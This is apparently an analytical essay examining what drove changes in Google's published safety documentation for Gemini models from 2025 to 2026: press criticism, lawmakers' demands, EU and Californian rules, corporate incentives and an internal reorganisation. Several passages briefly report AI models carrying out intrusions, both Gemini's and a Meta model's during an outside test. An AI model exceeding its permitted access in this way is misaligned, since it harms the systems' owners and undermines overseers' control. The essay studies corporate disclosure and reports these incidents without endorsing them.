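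SB 53 applies less clearly to restricted releases. Google's Fairwind partners may have had Gemini 4 Argon for up to 13 days before the safety report came out. Whether that was a deployment under the law depends on when they received the model and whether they were mainly evaluating it or using it for their own work.

### The order of events

| Date | What Google did | Criticism shortly before | Law at the time |
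|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | Published the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card | Fortune's article, 7 days earlier | No duty |
| 28 April 2025 | Added dangerous-capability results | Complaints about the thin card, 11 days earlier | No duty |
| 1 August 2025 | Published the Deep Think card on launch day | None specific; the letter came four weeks later | EU duties began the next day |
| 29 August 2025 | Named outside testers to TIME | The letter, the same day | EU duties in force, but not yet for this model |
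| 18 November 2025 | Published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro | The letter, 81 days earlier | EU duties in force, no fines yet |
| 19 February 2026 | Published only a summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro | None specific | SB 53 in force for seven weeks |
| 2 September 2026 | Covered Gemini 3.8 Flash's severe risks in four sentences | None specific | EU fines possible for a month |
| 13 October 2026 | Published the 217-page Argon report | Reports of Gemini's intrusions, 25 days earlier | SB 53 in force, EU fines possible |

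Google made all its improvements up to 1 August 2025 before the law required any of them, though it made those for Deep Think only a day before. It had said on 30 July that it would sign the European code, so it may have been preparing for the new rules. It also had a worrying test result to explain, which may have been another reason for the fuller disclosure.

Two documents clearly went beyond what the law required. Google published 25 pages on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when the European code required at most a public summary. The Argon report went much further. But the Gemini 3.1 Pro card was close to the Californian minimum. It may have fallen short on one point, because SB 53 requires a summary of outside evaluators' involvement and the card does not mention any, though Google may have covered this in another document.

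Only three of the changes in the table followed specific criticism within days, all in 2025. Google's confirmation of the intrusions in September 2026 also came in response to a newspaper's questions, but it disclosed an incident and did not change what Google publishes about its models.

### The longer card of 28 April 2025

Complaints that the first card was thin almost certainly did not prompt Google to run the dangerous-capability tests or decide to publish the results. Google published them 11 days after Kahn and Nolan reported Kevin Bankston's complaint, but it had already promised them in that first card. Some of the work, such as having experts judge the model's written answers, would also have been hard to finish in 11 days.

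They may have affected the form, since Google put the results in the card its critics were complaining about instead of a separate report.

The criticism between late March and 9 April is harder to rule out as a cause, because it came before the promise. Google told Fortune on 2 April that a safety report was "forthcoming", but this was in reply to a reporter who had asked where the report was. The next day, as TIME reported, Google's Tulsee Doshi linked the card's release to the model's production launch. If she meant general availability, which came on 17 June, Google published the card two months early, and criticism is the obvious reason. If she meant the change of label from "experimental" to "preview", Google published the card roughly when it had planned to.

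Google handled the next version, also a preview, differently. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, its post for developers announcing the 6 May version, says that Google had updated the model card too. The critics may have persuaded Google that people would now look for a card on the day of release, but updating an existing card is also much easier than writing one.

Google would probably have published the dangerous-capability results by the end of June even without the April criticism, because it had promised a technical report and had published such results in 2024. The criticism probably led Google to publish them several weeks earlier than it otherwise would have.

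### The naming of testers in August 2025

The case that criticism caused the disclosure is stronger for Google's naming of its outside testers in the last week of August. Google had announced no plan to name them, and no law required it to. Gemini 2.5 Pro was five months old, and Google had not just found a new danger in it. OpenAI and Anthropic had been naming some of their outside testers for longer, so their example does not explain why Google did so then.

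The letter and the reporter's questions arrived together, so it is unclear whether the letter alone would have prompted the fuller disclosures. Fortune's questions had not done so in April, which suggests that the lawmakers made a difference. Google may also have needed time to agree with UK AISI on what it could disclose.

The effect faded within months. Google named the same three companies, along with UK AISI, when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November, and Google DeepMind named the companies again on its website on 11 December. Two months later, it did not mention outside testers in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted database of what developers disclose about AI agents, notes that Google mentions outside involvement in adversarial testing of its consumer Gemini app but does not name anyone.

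Google also published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) on 22 September, 24 days after the letter. The timing is probably a coincidence, because the lawmakers had not asked for a new framework and the revision did not meet any of their demands.

### Why some models got long reports

Google published a lot about Gemini 3 Pro, much less about the models that followed, and then far more about Argon. Neither criticism nor law predicts this pattern well. Google cut back its public reporting on severe risks just after SB 53 took effect.

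The pattern fits the plan Google announced in April 2025 to publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Google published the Gemini 2.5 technical report in June 2025, the Gemini 3 report on severe risks in November, and the Argon report for Gemini 4 in October 2026. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and the later Flash models, which carry the Gemini 3 name, Google largely referred readers to earlier documents. Google DeepMind describes a similar division on its frontier safety page, with full results in safety reports and summaries in model cards. Google seems to have kept to this policy despite Bankston's objection.

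Deep Think is the main exception, since Google DeepMind published a full account of it partway through a model family. The danger a model poses explains this case well, and it probably explains some of the length of the Argon account. It does not explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro got a much shorter account than Gemini 3 Pro, since both crossed the same alert threshold for cyberattacks.

A plan for one report per family does not explain why the report grew from 25 pages to 217, or what Google put in it. The European code seems to have influenced the contents. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In the spring of 2025, Google's Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and deceptive alignment. Google added manipulation that September,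 two months after the code came out. It later organised the Argon report around the code's four risks and placed the automation of AI research under loss of control. The report's title, *Safety & Security Report*, is also one word short of the code's name for the document that developers send to the AI Office.

Google DeepMind's vocabulary also changed. In its September update, Google DeepMind (2025) described a process of "systematic risk identification", analysis of capabilities and "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which are the code's main steps in the same order. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind refers to its "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes", using the AI Act's term "systemic risk".

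Developers such as Google may also have influenced the code, because its drafters consulted them and could draw on their frameworks. But if Google had to write a long report for the AI Office anyway, publishing much of it would have taken little extra work. This seems the most likely way for the law to have contributed to the 217 pages, though it did not require Google to publish nearly that much.

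Rivals probably influenced the format too, since Mowshowitz sees other leading developers also moving towards holistic assessments. But OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing long system cards well before March 2025, so their example cannot explain why Google took until October 2026 to match them.

Google also faced new pressure from Washington. Shortly before the Argon announcement, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, joined other AI companies in signing a voluntary White House accord that promised stronger internal controls and monitoring, according to the Hindustan Times. Google had presumably written much of the report before either the accord or the press reports of the intrusions.

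### What Google says about its reasons

Google's stated reasons are mostly about the models. When it first presented Deep Think in May 2025, it said it was "taking extra time" over safety tests because the model was "defining the frontier", SecurityBrief US reported. It gave a similar reason for the longer Argon report. The mention there of "accountability to the public" could be a response to the critics, but nobody at Google is known to have credited the lawmakers, the press or a law with changing what the company publishes.

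That silence is weak evidence, because Google maintains that it broke no promise, and crediting its critics would imply that its earlier practice had fallen short. When Kent Walker announced that Google would sign the European code, he warned about requirements that could expose trade secrets. His warning makes it a little more likely that Google adopted the code's structure because it had to.

### The lawmakers' three demands

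By late 2026 Google had partly met two of the three demands in PauseAI UK's letter and had not met the other. This does not prove that Google was responding to the letter, since it published its first launch-day card before the letter.

Google has partly met the lawmakers' demand to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. It now publishes model cards for its main models, including previews, on the day they are released. In May 2025 it was testing mainly at regular intervals, but by November it was also tying a round of tests to "the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model". However, Google has not publicly accepted the lawmakers' definition. Google DeepMind's index of model cards, with entries up to 5 November 2026, does not list Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced on 28 October. If the public could use Carbon by then, the missing card was the kind of lapse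 the lawmakers had complained about.

Google has not met the demand for a specific timeline. In April 2025 it promised regular reports, but it dropped that promise within weeks. It now publishes on launch day, which is sooner than most timetables would require, but it has not committed to continuing. SB 53 partly makes up for the missing commitment, because a developer can face a penalty for publishing its summary late.

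Google has partly met the demand to name each model's testers and say when they tested it. It came closest with Gemini 3 Pro, but gave no dates. A British minister, rather than Google, disclosed UK AISI's tests of Argon. Governments now seem to be supplying some of this information themselves. The Indian Express reports that UK AISI published a letter in September 2026 saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

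### What would separate the explanations

Nobody can observe what Google would have published without the criticism, and a single company has no comparison group. Other developers provide limited evidence. Meta refused to sign the European code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. If signing were enough to produce good safety documents, xAI's should have improved and Meta's should have lagged, but the Future of Life Institute reported roughly the opposite in the summer of 2026. Signing is clearly not enough, though it may still have mattered at Google, which has more to lose from a fine based on turnover.

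PauseAI targeted Google, and the lawmakers wrote only to that company. If their letter had a lasting effect, Google should have improved more than its rivals on the things they asked for. A researcher could test this by checking whether each developer's releases before and after August 2025 named the testers and gave the dates of their work.

Google's next documents will provide more evidence. If Google is still following its policy of one full report per model family, Gemini 4 Carbon should get a short card that refers readers to the Argon report. Another full report would probably mean that Google has changed the policy. A long report on a model well below every threshold would be evidence against the idea that Google writes longer reports because models are more dangerous.

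The best evidence is in private files. A plan to publish the dangerous-capability results that was dated before 25 March 2025 would show that the critics did not cause Google to disclose them, but emails about bringing the date forward would show that the critics sped up the disclosure. The AI Office could also compare its confidential report on Argon with the public one to see how much Google wrote because it had to and how much it added by choice.

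## What the incentives of a diversified company predict

Google earns most of its money from advertising, and few advertisers read model cards. It might therefore care less about criticism of its safety documents than a company that sells little besides AI models. But an AI scandal could hurt Google products unrelated to Gemini, and the governments that care about AI safety also regulate many of Google's other businesses.

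### A rule for deciding how much to publish

Suppose a company has to choose between a short model card and a full safety report. On purely financial grounds, it should publish the full report if

p × R × s > C

where p is the probability that a thin card leads to damaging criticism, R is the revenue exposed to that criticism, and s is the share of that revenue the company would lose. C is the cost of the fuller report, including staff time, any trade secrets it gives away and the sales lost if the launch has to wait. Some losses, such as a regulator's goodwill, don't show up directly in revenue, but the company can put a rough price on them and add them to the left-hand side.

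This version makes publishing look a little too attractive. A full report does not prevent all criticism, as Zvi Mowshowitz's complaints about the Gemini 4 Argon report show, so p should be the amount by which publishing lowers the probability. A full report can also contain bad news that draws more criticism.

The rule compares amounts of money, which weakens the usual argument that Google can ignore AI critics because AI is a small part of its business. Even a small share of Google's revenue may be more money than a large share of a smaller company's, and a safety report probably costs about the same to write at either company.

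### A worked example

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $402.8 billion in 2025. Of its three reporting segments, Google Services brought in $342.7 billion, Google Cloud $58.7 billion, and Other Bets, which include the self-driving taxi company Waymo, $1.5 billion. Within Google Services, advertising brought in $294.7 billion, or 73% of Alphabet's total revenue, and subscriptions, platforms and devices brought in $48.0 billion.

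The table compares Alphabet with an invented company that earns all of its $20 billion revenue from AI models. It assumes a 10% chance that criticism of a thin model card spreads to customers. The loss rates are illustrative because no measurements are known. The table assumes that advertisers hardly react, Google Cloud's business customers react somewhat more, and the AI company's customers react most because they buy only models from it.

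| Business | Annual revenue | Assumed share lost if criticism spreads | Loss if criticism spreads | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google advertising | $294.7bn | 0.01% | $29m | $3m |
| Google subscriptions, platforms and devices | $48.0bn | 0.1% | $48m | $5m |
| Google Cloud | $58.7bn | 0.5% | $294m | $29m |
| Other Bets | $1.5bn | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Alphabet, total | $402.8bn | 0.09% | $371m | $37m |
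| Invented AI company | $20.0bn | 2% | $400m | $40m |

On these assumptions, Alphabet's expected loss is about the same as that of a company one-twentieth its size. Google Cloud accounts for nearly four-fifths of Alphabet's expected loss but only 15% of its revenue. Google Cloud's share of the loss depends heavily on the assumed rates. If advertisers cut their spending by 0.1% instead of 0.01%, advertising would contribute as much to the loss as Google Cloud does.

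If a full report costs either company $10 million, both should write one. Suppose, though, that only a report published at launch prevents the loss, and that each day of delay costs Alphabet $3 million. Alphabet should then hold back a model for at most nine days to finish its report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first model card came 22 days after the model, and its dangerous-capability results came 34 days after, so a company reasoning this way would have launched first and published later, as Google did.

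The AI company would wait even less time. If a new model is its main source of growth and each day of delay costs it $10 million, it should wait only three days. Depending on AI sales makes criticism more damaging but also makes delay more expensive. Either company can avoid most of the problem by preparing the report while it finishes the model.

Regulators could change the result far more than customers could. The maximum European fine under the rules on general-purpose AI is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $12.1 billion for Alphabet and $600 million for the AI company. A thin card that raised the chance of the maximum fine by one percentage point would add $121 million to Alphabet's expected loss and $6 million to the AI company's. The European Commission is very unlikely to impose the maximum over one thin card, and it could not impose any fine under these rules in 2025. But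 diversification makes a lapse more expensive in this respect, because the maximum fine over Gemini is calculated from turnover that includes Search.

### Four predictions that pull in different directions

Advertising income and an established brand should make specialist criticism affect Alphabet less. Google Cloud's customers matter most in the example, but those who distrust Gemini can switch to another model and keep paying Google. Alphabet says in its 2025 annual report that its cloud service offers more than 200 foundation models, including some from other companies. No customer accounts for more than 10% of Alphabet's revenue, so no single buyer has much power to demand better safety documents.

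Alphabet's accounts also make it hard to see whether criticism has hurt Gemini. Revenue from the models is spread across advertising, subscriptions and cloud services. Much of the cost of developing them is reported outside all three segments, in a category called Alphabet-level activities. *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* reports that this category lost $16.8 billion in 2025. Alphabet (2026) says in its results for the year that the category consists primarily of shared AI research. The accounts contain no figure that would show investors whether the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro report cost the company anything.

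The shared brand should have the opposite effect and make open defiance riskier. People who lose trust in Google over AI may also lose trust in it to handle their email or their children's YouTube accounts. In the annual report, Alphabet warns that problems with AI may bring regulatory action and damage its reputation, and that its business depends on strong brands. This is weak evidence of what worries its managers, since companies list almost every possible risk in this part of an annual report. Alphabet's exposure to governments is easier to demonstrate. About 52% of its revenue comes from outside the United States, and it faces rules on competition, privacy, online content and AI in many countries. A government that Google defies over AI may also be deciding a competition case against it.

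A company with so many products is also likely to have backlogs and gaps in its documentation, especially for minor models, even if nobody at Google wants to hide anything.

Finally, Alphabet should be able to afford long reports easily once management wants them. It spent $61.1 billion on research and development in 2025, so the $10 million report in the example would cost less than it spent in an hour and a half. Google should therefore be able to go from thin cards to very long reports quickly, while a poorer company might lengthen its reports more slowly.

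Changes in Alphabet's finances in 2026 affect two of these predictions. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Infobae's *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en el tercer trimestre* (2026). That was 24% of Alphabet's revenue, while advertising's share had fallen to 64%. If Google Cloud's customers are the most sensitive to AI criticism, Google should now care more about its safety documents than it did in March 2025.

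Alphabet also spent more cash than it generated, for the second quarter in a row. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) puts the shortfall at $9.1 billion and attributes it to heavy spending on data centres. Alphabet can still easily afford a safety report, but a company that has spent this much on computing capacity wants models on sale quickly, so delaying a release probably costs more than it used to.

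Together, the predictions can explain either response to criticism, since advertising would account for Google ignoring a critic and the shared brand would account for it giving way. The theory is testable only if it specifies when each effect should be stronger. The most natural way to do this seems to be to distinguish critics by their power over the rest of Google's business. Google should then concede little to specialists who complain about a model card, and more to politicians, regulators and newspapers with a large general readership.

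### Research on companies that activists target

Studies of consumer boycotts provide some independent evidence about when companies give way. The comparison is imperfect because PauseAI and the lawmakers asked Google to publish more and did not organise a boycott, but boycotts also often work by embarrassing a company.

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) used newspaper reports of boycotts in the United States from 1990 to 2005 to study why some companies conceded and others did not. He found that boycotts were more likely to succeed when they attracted a lot of media attention, especially if the company had already suffered attacks on its reputation and falling sales. Because King found his cases in newspapers, the study probably omits boycotts that got no coverage, so it cannot show how companies respond to them.

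King's findings suggest that Google was hard to pressure in 2025. The campaign got some coverage, mostly in the business press and TIME, but Alphabet's revenue rose 15% that year. In a summary of his work by the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King adds that activists now target so many companies that it may be better for a company to "wait it out" than to act on a boycott that could soon drop out of the news. Google more or less did this after the lawmakers' letter. It gave statements to two publications and is not known to have replied further.

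David Baron and Daniel Diermeier's *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007) models a campaign mathematically as a game in which an activist group chooses a target, makes a demand and threatens to harm the company if it refuses. In the model, companies that seem likely to give way attract campaigns, so a company can gain from a reputation for resisting. This would give Google a reason to deny any breach even while it changed its practice, because an admission might invite further demands. The model shows only that such behaviour would be rational under its assumptions, and there is no direct evidence that Google reasoned this way.

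Companies can also respond without conceding anything. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, examined 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005 and counted the targets' "prosocial claims", public statements about their good works or social commitments. Companies made significantly more of these claims after a boycott began. The increase was larger when the boycott got more media attention, when the company had a better reputation, and when it had already made many such claims. McDonnell and King argue that the claims dilute the bad publicity without recognising the activists or their complaint.

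One of their examples shows why a campaign can matter even if customers keep buying. In the late 1980s, the Earth Island Institute organised a boycott of Heinz's Star-Kist tuna over fishing methods that killed dolphins. Its executive director wanted people to associate the killing of dolphins with a company that presented itself as caring and health-conscious. He did not claim that the boycott would noticeably reduce sales. PauseAI's choice of Google was similar, because Google DeepMind had a fairly good reputation for safety to protect.

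McDonnell and King also found an exception, which they call buffering, that may fit Google. A company with both a high reputation and a long record of prosocial claims tends to feel protected, which makes it less likely to respond at all. Google had a strong brand and had published annual reports on responsible AI for years, so its brief reply to the lawmakers is about what this finding would predict.

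McDonnell and King's distinction between prosocial claims and concessions is useful for judging what Google published later. The new version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and its partnership with the British government in December both displayed a commitment to safety without meeting any of the three demands in the letter. They could be prosocial claims, though Google may have planned both anyway. Naming the outside testers was a concession, because the lawmakers had asked for it. The Argon report fits neither category well. It is too detailed, and too frank about some of the model's dangers, to be only public relations, but Google did not present it as a response to anyone.

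Political pressure can harm a company in ways other than lost customers. *Blacklisted Businesses* tested whether politicians distance themselves from boycotted companies, measured by refunded campaign contributions, invitations to testify in Congress and government contracts. It found that boycotts led to significantly more refunded contributions. If British politicians had distanced themselves from Google in a similar way, defiance would have been expensive, since the government is a potential customer for Gemini. But ministers signed the partnership with Google less than four months after the lawmakers' letter.

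### What the August 2026 reorganisation changed

The decision rule treats Google as if one person made every choice, but the people who do the work of a safety report are not always the ones affected when it is missing. Spending weeks on a report takes up Google DeepMind researchers' time and may delay a launch. If the report is missing, Google Cloud's salespeople may have to explain the gap to customers, and Google's lobbyists may have to explain it to governments. An AI laboratory that makes these decisions largely alone may therefore give too little weight to the effects on the rest of the company. Central control should partly correct this, although it also gives lawyers and lobbyists more influence over what the laboratory publishes.

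Google moved towards central control in August 2026. On 5 August it announced that Demis Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described the change as part of an upheaval at a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that day in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run the division and report to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu would oversee the development of the Gemini models, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and outside developers.

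Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture" and to work on medical research. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, writes that a second, less comfortable account of his departure differs somewhat from his. She adds that Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to California within the past year, and that control of Gemini moved with him. Whatever the reason Hassabis left, the person in charge of Gemini now works near Google's headquarters and answers directly to the executive responsible for the whole company.

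Neither message mentions safety testing or documentation. Pichai wrote that Google had to "move fast and with clear purpose", which suggests he was more worried about falling behind rivals than about publishing too little. But a memo about new jobs is weak evidence of policy, and two months later Google withheld Argon from ordinary customers while it worked on the model's safeguards.

In the other part of the reorganisation, Google decided to move a team of about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the team's work included testing models for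 nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically.

Some members of the team feared the move would make their research less independent and leave them less able to detect threats. They expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, and without that access they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused. Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes. It said many teams across the company worked on AI safety, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would help them better inform safety decisions about models and products.

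Google had used nearly the opposite argument two years earlier. In April 2024, when it moved its Responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind, *Building for our AI future* explained that they would "be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Both arguments can be sensible, since testers benefit from access to developers and from working with one another. Google now says that safety teams will be closer together, but its published statement doesn't explain how the team will keep the access that Google considered important in 2024, so it doesn't address the concerns of staff who are worried about being further from the models.

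Global Affairs could make the documentation more complete or more cautious. It has good reason to want complete documents because it deals with the governments and laws that make a missing report a problem for Google. Kent Walker was the division's president when he announced that Google would sign the European code. But the division also has good reason to avoid embarrassing findings, and staff who depend on it may write more cautiously.

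The documents Google has published since then do not settle the matter, because Google had probably finished much of the testing for them before the team changed divisions. The four-sentence account of the severe risks of Gemini 3.8 Flash came out on 2 September, around the time of the move, and the very long Argon report followed six weeks later. A better test would be whether Google continues to describe troubling behaviour in future reports in as much detail as it did for Gemini 3 Pro, when the team was still in Google DeepMind.

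### The predictions against Google's record

Much of Google's behaviour fits the prediction that it can ignore specialists without serious harm to its business. Kevin Bankston objected in April 2025 to the plan for one full report per model family, and Google seems to have followed the plan anyway. Its business also showed no obvious damage. Google Cloud revenue was 48% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. The Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users by February 2026 and more than 950 million by August. Google might have grown even faster with better documents, but any loss was too small to show in these figures.

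The model cards of April 2025 fit this prediction less well, because journalists and specialists probably got Google to publish some results sooner without any help from politicians. But Google gave up little by moving faster, since it had already planned to publish much of the material.

Google's public statements closely fit the prediction about defiance. It has never denied that it owes the public a safety report on a leading model. It insisted that it was keeping its commitments, called the missing documents "forthcoming", and later said that it would sign the European code. OpenAI, which depends far more on AI, said openly that GPT-4.1 did not need a report. But denying a breach is an easy way to avoid defiance, and it does not require a company to publish anything more.

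Google confirmed the UK AI Security Institute's role only after the lawmakers' letter, not when Fortune asked in the spring. This is the clearest support for the idea that Google responds to critics according to their power. But most of those lawmakers had no direct power over Google, and it did not give them the timeline they wanted. Google also did not volunteer its account of Gemini's intrusions before The Wall Street Journal reported them, even though a government might notice them.

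The number of products Google makes does not fully explain the gaps in its safety documentation. Limited time may explain both the apparent backlog of cards in April 2025 and the chain of references between Google's Flash cards. But an overstretched company should document its most dangerous models first, and Google published cards for its music generators but none for its two restricted cybersecurity models. Either someone decided that the cybersecurity models did not need public cards, or nobody with enough authority decided to require them.

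Google's Flash models are also a problem for the decision rule. Pichai wrote in August 2026 that Flash was "in high demand", so criticism of these models puts revenue at risk. Yet Google gives them some of its shortest cards. This fits the rule if customers do not care about the missing detail, or if Google thinks the models are too similar to earlier ones to attract much criticism. Both explanations are plausible, but without an independent measure of how much customers care, almost any card would be consistent with the rule.

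Google's wealth is consistent with the sudden growth from four sentences on Gemini 3.8 Flash to 217 pages on Argon. Google produced the second document within six weeks of the first, so it clearly has enough money and staff to write more about its cheaper models, and a lack of resources cannot excuse their thin model cards. But wealth explains only how Google can write long reports when its managers want them, not whether or when they will want them.

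### Meta and Microsoft

Meta and Microsoft are also very large, have many products and deal with regulators around the world. If diversification determined how a company documents its models, their records should resemble Google's.

Meta's record fits this prediction only in part. Its card for Llama 4 was as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as one would expect if other income lets a company neglect its documents. But Google later published much fuller cards and Meta did not, and Meta openly refused to sign the European code. Meta has a lot to lose in Europe, where regulators have repeatedly fined it over other matters, so exposure to regulators evidently does not stop a company from defying them. Meta was quicker than Google, however, to disclose its model's intrusion during an outside test, which it described more than six weeks before Google described Gemini's.

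One possible reason is that Meta is large but not very diversified. It earns almost all its revenue from advertising on its own services, whereas Google also sells AI to businesses through a fast-growing cloud division. Meta let people download Llama for free, so few customers could ask for a safety report before signing a contract. This suggests that who pays for the models matters more than how many other businesses a company has.

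Microsoft should be a good test of that idea, because it sells mostly to companies and governments and depends much less on advertising than Google does. Microsoft also signed the European code. Mamirov and colleagues gave it a high score for documentation, which is consistent with business customers demanding more documentation. But they gave xAI a similar score, so this is only weak support for the idea.

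Microsoft is also hard to compare with Google because it built much of its AI business on OpenAI's models. For those products, OpenAI writes the main system card and takes most of the criticism if the card is late. A fair comparison would be limited to models that Microsoft trained itself, and based on when it published each model's safety documents and whether it changed anything after complaints.

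AI-focused companies differ from one another at least as much as diversified ones do. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index, the gap between Anthropic's and xAI's scores was twice the gap between Google's and Meta's. xAI is an imperfect example, since it had also acquired the social network X, and the index covers much more than safety documentation. Still, a company's score could not have been predicted with much confidence just from whether it had other sources of income.

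Diversification also cannot explain most of the changes in Google's safety documentation over time. Alphabet already earned most of its money from advertising in March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety document, and it still did in October 2026, when it published 217 pages on Argon. The growth of Google Cloud might account for a gradual improvement, since more of Alphabet's revenue now comes from business customers. But it does not account for a full report on Gemini 3 Pro, followed by thin cards for most of the next year and then the longest report Google had written. Those changes fit decisions about particular models and model families much better than Google's mix of businesses.
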